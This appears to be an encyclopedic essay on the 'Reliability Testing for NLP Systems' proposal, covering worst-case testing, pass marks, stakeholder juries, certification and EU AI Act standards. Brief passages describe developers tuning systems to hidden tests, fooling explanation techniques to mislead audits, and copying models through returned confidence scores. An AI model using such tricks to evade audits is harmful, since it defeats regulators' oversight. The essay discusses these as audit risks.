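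More information about the speaker might help. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a research competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ terms, in which one task provided only the text of each tweet and another added context such as the user's biography. A tester could keep the tweet fixed and vary the biography, which would make the speaker's identity a dimension specific enough to sample. But many users do not state their identity, and an abusive user could lie about it.

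Even knowing the speaker would not settle every case. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judge 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Each annotator judged posts with a slur that their own community had reclaimed. The researchers told them to assume that the post's author belonged to that community and asked whether moderation software should report the post. Agreement was only 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the slur, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample was small and came from networks for people who work in AI, so it is a poor guide to how divided these communities are, but it is enough to show that knowing a speaker's membership does not produce one agreed label.

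*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the output of eight language-model systems with the majority view of those annotators, which it treated as the right answer. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. Some of the low agreement must come from the majority view itself, since the annotators disagreed so much with one another.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions improved some systems and worsened others. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved most, but mainly by becoming more lenient. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

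Leaving out the posts that divide the annotators would remove many of the cases that worried Tan and his co-authors. It would be more honest for a tester to record the share of annotators who would flag each post and compare the system's output with that share.

### Setting the pass mark

For worst-case tests, Tan and colleagues recommend stating the threshold as the difference between a system's average-case and worst-case performance. Suppose the permitted gap is 0.10:

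| System | Average case | Worst case | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 | Fails |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Passes |

System A's worst-case performance is better than System B's average performance, yet only B passes. Measuring the gap between average and worst-case performance as a percentage of the average doesn't help, because A's loss is 22.5 per cent and B's is 9.1 per cent.

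The gap between the average and worst-case scores can also hide the failure the test is meant to detect, because both scores come from variants along the same dimension. For example, a grader might score 0.90 on standard English, but 0.50 on average and 0.48 at worst on colloquial English. Its gap would be 0.02, so it would pass easily because it does almost equally badly on all colloquial English. Comparing the worst-case score with the score on ordinary held-out data would expose this. "Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" recommends using the same metric for all three scores so that people can compare them, but it leaves the held-out score out of the threshold.

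A developer could even pass by making the system worse on its easier inputs. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", which satisfies rules that require only equality between groups. It proposes instead a minimum standard for every group, which nobody can meet by lowering another group's results. DOCTOR needs a minimum worst-case score for the same reason. With a minimum of 0.60, System B would fail.

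Exam companies already combine a minimum with limits on gaps. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe three common rules for essay-scoring software:

- Its agreement with human raters should be at least 0.70.
- That agreement should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
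- Its average mark should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

These rules concern typical performance, so they would not replace a worst-case test. They also depend heavily on the choice of metric. Casabianca and colleagues describe an exam question where the software's agreement with humans was 0.86 and the difference in average marks was 0.01, both well within acceptable limits. But the software scored 0.25, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of how well it predicted the average mark human raters would give. Tan and colleagues treat the choice of metric as beyond their paper's scope, but it could decide whether the software passed on that exam question.

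### Whose priorities count

Tan and colleagues expect that finding possible dimensions will be fairly straightforward with expert help, but they concede that ranking them is "a question of values and power". A ministry that can test only spelling or second-language grammar has to choose between protecting dyslexic students and protecting students who speak another language at home. A linguist can say how common each kind of variation is, but that does not settle whose interests come first.

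"Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" proposes a code of ethics and adequate representation for everyone affected. It suggests something like a community jury to help rank dimensions before release and report problems afterwards. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* describes a community jury as a group of people affected by a technology who learn about a project from experts, deliberate together and give feedback. According to Microsoft's *responsible innovation the next wave of design thinking*, jury members, unlike members of a focus group, hear directly from specialists on the product team, and the product's decision-makers hear their concerns. The name "jury" overstates the group's power, however, because a company can ignore its feedback, whereas a court has to act on a jury's verdict.

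Tan and his co-authors admit that full collaboration will not be feasible for every system. They expect ethicists to help set company or industry standards, and NLP practitioners with some ethics training to stand in for them on development teams. Small teams can collect complaints through an online form, and low-risk products need less consultation. But someone has to judge which products are low-risk, and if the developer does, the developer also decides how much say other people get.

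"Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" does not explain who chooses the advocates or who prevails when they disagree with the experts. It calls for advocates to be involved so that the ranking reflects stakeholders' interests, but it also describes linguists as best equipped to decide which linguistic phenomena have high priority, and ethicists to decide which sensitive attributes do. Experts and policymakers write the final requirements, and ethicists set the pass marks. Advocates have a voice in these decisions, but the paper never gives them the final say.

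Better representation would not remove the problem, because people from the same community want different things. In Chance and colleagues' study, one annotator might want a post left up and another want it removed, even when both assumed that its author belonged to their community. Including both people would make their disagreement known, but DOCTOR has no rule for resolving it.

The paper also leaves unclear what happens when people object to the system itself. Tan and his coauthors hope that asking who will use a system, and how its failures would affect the most underrepresented people, will help people decide whether it should exist at all. A system that fails its tests should not go into use. But if a community jury opposed any automated grading of essays, however accurate, the six steps would not require the ministry to listen.

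## Standards, certification and law, and how the proposal was received

In the Singapore example the education ministry acts as a regulator, but it would not be the only body testing the software. Tan and colleagues suggest that tests have owners at three levels, each building its own:

| Who owns the tests | When they run them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The development team | Regularly during development | Find weaknesses in one system for its particular users |
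| A red team inside the company | In regular audits, after incidents, before major releases, and on randomly chosen live systems | Hold all the company's language products to one standard |
| An independent regulator | During product certification and external audits | Enforce minimum safety and fairness across an industry |

A red team is a group of employees who look for security holes in their own company's products. Tan and colleagues want specialised red teams made up of NLP experts. They expect companies to set stricter standards than regulators do, partly to protect their brands. They compare the regulator's standards to IEC 60335-1, a minimum safety standard for household appliances.

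The company level looks the weakest. A red team works for the business that wants to release the product, and the proposal allows the team to write the standards it tests against. Tan and colleagues want companies to publish those standards, which would let outsiders see whether a standard is lenient, but not whether the red team applied it honestly.

"Reliability Testing for NLP Systems" proposes reporting results in model cards, short public documents that state a model's training data, intended use, performance and limits. A developer would add the dimensions tested, the metrics, and the average-case and worst-case scores, and could keep the altered sentences for auditors. This is useful and takes little work. But the developer adds the scores only after the system has passed every test, so a reader would not learn how often it failed before that. The card would also need to state the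 number of variants tried, because readers can't interpret a worst-case score without it.

### Matching strictness to risk

Tan and colleagues accept that heavy regulation of every application could slow innovation, so they want requirements to rise with the harm a failure could do. A low-risk product might need tests on fewer dimensions. Their paper includes no method for deciding which products are low-risk, but three of its six authors supplied part of such a method a year later.

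In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) use essay grading to show how much the harm from the same software can depend on its use. A slightly inaccurate grader does little harm if it only comments on ungraded homework. It does more if the marks count towards a student's annual ranking, and more still in a national exam that decides what the student can study at university. The harm also depends on how many people the system affects, whether they belong to a protected group such as children, and whether they can choose to deal with a human instead.

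The paper sorts risks into two orders. First-order risks come from the choices people make when they conceive, design and build a system. There are nine: the intended use, misuse, the learning algorithm, the training data, robustness, design, faulty code, difficulty of control, and behaviour that the system acquires after release. Second-order risks are the real-world harms that result, such as injury, discrimination, security breaches, loss of privacy, environmental damage and damage to the organisation. For example, a team might train an automated grader on too little colloquial English, the grader might misread it, and poorer students might lose marks.

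Tracing a harm back in this way leads to a decision that somebody can change. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter also argue that a team can safely ignore a second-order risk if its system is not vulnerable to the associated first-order one. Their own example of driverless cars counts against this. The cars might draw people away from public transport and so increase traffic, which would happen because the cars worked. You could count that as a risk of the intended use, but every system has an intended use, so this rule would save little work.

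In 2021 Tan and colleagues expected much of the pressure on developers to come from customers, who would insist on certified products to avoid legal trouble and bad publicity. In 2022 Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter put more emphasis on regulators. They wrote that accountability cannot exist without the threat of consequences for non-compliance, and that regulators have to supply that threat. They saw a similar problem inside companies, where a rule that blocks unfair products from release will not work if the company rewards engineers more for increasing user engagement.

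They also warn that impact assessments may capture only the harms that are easy to compute. The same criticism applies to DOCTOR, because it allows only dimensions for which someone can generate examples. Tan also co-wrote *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (2022) with Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues, which covers managing the text used to train language models.

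### Turning vague rules into testable ones

When the reliability paper appeared, legislators were drafting AI laws in very general terms. A bill in Washington state, for instance, would have made public agencies report "potential disparate impacts on marginalized communities" before using automated decision systems. Tan and colleagues argue that companies respond to such wording by choosing whichever definition of fairness they find most reasonable or easiest to implement. Rules that named specific dimensions, such as gender pronouns, would be enforceable because an inspector could test an automated grader on them, which is not possible with a term as general as "fairness".

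Language and software change faster than parliaments can amend statutes, which is a good reason not to put that much detail in a law. The European Union leaves the detail to standards bodies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act sets general requirements and technical standards specify them. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has approved it as a "harmonised" standard, authorities presume that products following it comply with the law. Tan and colleagues' argument therefore applies more to the standards than to the Act.

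The Act is no more specific than the language they criticised. The Commission's 2021 proposal was the first official draft to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the final text keeps the distinction. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those from interaction with people. It does not name any kind of language variation or set a pass mark. On measurement, it only requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act does not define robustness or "consistent" performance.

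Article 15's wording also raises the problem that led Tan and colleagues to prefer the term "reliability", since a sentence in colloquial English is neither an error nor a fault. Nolte and colleagues interpret the robustness duty as covering unintentional causes, including differences between the training data and real use, and the cybersecurity duty as covering deliberate attacks. Dialect would then come under robustness, but Article 15 mentions adversarial examples only under cybersecurity. A developer might therefore run attacks to guard against criminals without considering that the same tests could help students.

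The standards that could settle such questions are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

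The new law postponed the duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring as a high-risk use, and the duties for such uses now begin on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI.

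Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, gives the status of the other standards in July. CEN and CENELEC had published a European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, the people who would set DOCTOR's pass marks. A European standard on managing bias, which would address what those marks should cover, was still in development.

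The draft international standard ISO/IEC 23282 deals directly with how to evaluate NLP systems. DIN (2026), the German standards body, held a public enquiry on it from 4 September to 4 November 2026. The contents list DIN published covers dozens of tasks, from detecting insults to translation, with metrics such as accuracy, F1 and BLEU. It includes a chapter on systems with several components, which fits Tan and colleagues' insistence on testing the whole pipeline. But no heading mentions dialect, language variation or worst-case tests, and none covers essay grading. The requirements for test data share a single page with those for computing resources.

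The draft's purpose probably explains the gap. According to DIN's entry for the project, titled *Artificial Intelligence*, its scope is measuring the quality of a system's results to assess its "functional suitability". That is closer to what Tan and colleagues call functionality (that a program works as intended) than to reliability.

A separate European standard on robustness may fill part of the gap. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records a joint project on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025. DIN now also lists a project on robustness alone, which began on 4 August 2026, about 16 months before the duties for exam graders take effect.

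Even a standard that arrives on time could leave out the people whom Tan and colleagues want to include. Nolte and colleagues note that standard-setting traditionally involves "stakeholders, such as providers of AI systems", whereas DOCTOR uses "stakeholders" to mean the people a system affects. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, dated 27 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho also called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more open.

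### Testing without seeing the code

Outside auditors often struggle to get access, because companies do not want to share code they regard as intellectual property. Writing a custom test for every system would also take too much work. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend black-box tests, which need only a system's inputs and outputs. A regulator could write one test of grammatical variation and run it on every essay grader on the market, without help from the companies that made them.

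Seeing inside a system doesn't guarantee understanding it. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter mention research in which people fooled a common technique for explaining a neural network's predictions, and they warn that developers might use such tricks to mislead an audit. Developers have less room to mislead a tester who compares the marks an automated grader gives to two versions of an essay, though the tester still has to trust that schools will use the same grader.

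However, a black-box tester can miss failures. Tan's later work with Raina is good evidence of this, since testers need an overconfident model's raw scores to recalibrate it, and without graded scores they have little to guide the search for rare failures. Black-box tests are also better at showing that a system fails than at explaining why. Knowing that it fails may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to certify it, but the developer who has to repair it needs to know why.

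Tan and colleagues suggest that if black-box testing proves too limiting, the NLP community should agree on a standard set of items that every system exports for testers. One candidate is gradients, which indicate how small changes inside the model or to its input would affect its error.

Exporting more data also carries a risk. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter describe how researchers have copied models through online services by using the confidence scores returned with each answer. A company would therefore have reason not to publish such data, but less reason to withhold them from a regulator bound to keep them confidential.

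### Keeping the regulator's tests secret

Tan and colleagues call it critical that regulators keep their tests separate and hidden from developers. Otherwise a developer could tune a system to the test, and neither regulators nor the public could trust a passing result. Test data can also reach a system by accident. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter point out that GPT-3's developers discovered only after training that some benchmark test data had leaked into the training set.

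Secrecy is unfair, though, to a developer whose system fails because the test is bad. If the system failed on invalid sentences, like many of those RobTest produced by substituting synonyms, the developer would have a legitimate complaint but could not make it without seeing the sentences. The regulator could publish the dimensions, metrics and pass marks in advance and release the failed sentences afterwards. Tan and colleagues already want testers to store those sentences for audits, so releasing them would take little extra work.

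Hidden tests are also hard to combine with black-box testing. Many language products run on their maker's own computers, so the regulator would have to send its test sentences to the company it wants to hide them from. The company could record them, so a fixed set of test sentences might stay secret for only one use.

A worst-case search holds up better because it looks for new variants each time and the regulator can start from new sentences, but the rules for generating variants would stay the same. If a regulator always used Multi-VALUE to imitate Singaporean English, a developer could train on Multi-VALUE's output and pass without handling real Singaporeans' English any better. The regulator would also need to test on some text written by people.

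### Certifying applications rather than language models

Tan and colleagues expect certificates to go to finished systems, such as one that answers customers' enquiries, rather than to general-purpose language models that developers will train further for particular tasks. Their exam example supports this, because the same language model could be part of both a history grader and a grammar grader. Nobody can say whether its sensitivity to grammar is a fault without knowing which exam it will grade.

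Testing each application separately is a problem because many applications share a model. If a hundred automated graders rely on a model that handles colloquial English badly, a hundred tests may find the same weakness, and the graders' developers may be unable to correct it in the model itself. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter acknowledge that teams who build on someone else's model give up control over its training data, and that independent researchers cannot audit the private datasets behind some models. People also use general-purpose models directly, as chat assistants, for tasks that no certificate would have covered.

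The EU's AI Act regulates both AI systems and models, but mainly systems. Nolte and colleagues note that it does not regulate a model built only to translate or classify, although it may regulate a system that contains one. It does regulate general-purpose models, in a chapter that Parliament and the Council added to the Commission's 2021 proposal, according to the European Parliament briefing. General-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk face further duties, some of them related to robustness and cybersecurity.

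As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. Tan and colleagues took too narrow a view of what the law would regulate, but their doubts about certifying general-purpose models have not yet been properly tested.

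### Reception and later work

The paper received a best paper nomination at ACL, and VentureBeat covered it in a 2021 article on Salesforce's chatbots. Tan and his collaborators wrote much of the later work closest to the paper.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ReCode*, applied a similar idea to models that write programs. They devised more than 30 changes to a prompt, such as renaming a function or reformatting the code, and measured a model's worst-case behaviour under each type of change. Two difficulties with testing ordinary language are smaller here, because running a program gives objective evidence of whether it is correct, and annotators confirmed that over 90 per cent of the altered prompts kept their meaning. The models were most sensitive to changes in syntax.

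*NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2023) provides 117 ways of altering text and 23 ways of selecting part of a dataset. The alterations include human mistakes and the variation between social groups that the reliability paper is about. Dhole and colleagues call the project participatory, but the participants were its many software contributors, not people an NLP system might harm. Tan sat on the steering committee, so the project is not independent evidence of the reliability paper's influence.

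The work closest to commercial products was *BotSIM* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a tool that simulates customers talking to a chatbot. It paraphrases their requests, reports where the chatbot fails and suggests fixes. Its developers, including Tan and Joty, tried it on two commercial chatbot platforms. It serves much the same purpose as the tests that Tan and colleagues wanted development teams to run.

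Tan also helped investigate why some dimensions cause more trouble than others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, tested four models on eight kinds of change to a text. The better a model learned to recognise a change, the worse it was at ignoring it. A tester who cannot test everything might use this finding to decide which dimensions to test first, although it would identify those on which a model is fragile, not those that matter most to its users.

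These projects develop the tests but do not address who chooses them. RobTest, which Chen, Gao and colleagues built without Tan, has a similar design, but that does not establish that they took the idea from him. A citation would not show that anyone had adopted DOCTOR, either. To adopt it, a company or regulator would have to consult the people a system affects, set a pass mark for each dimension, and keep a failing system out of use.
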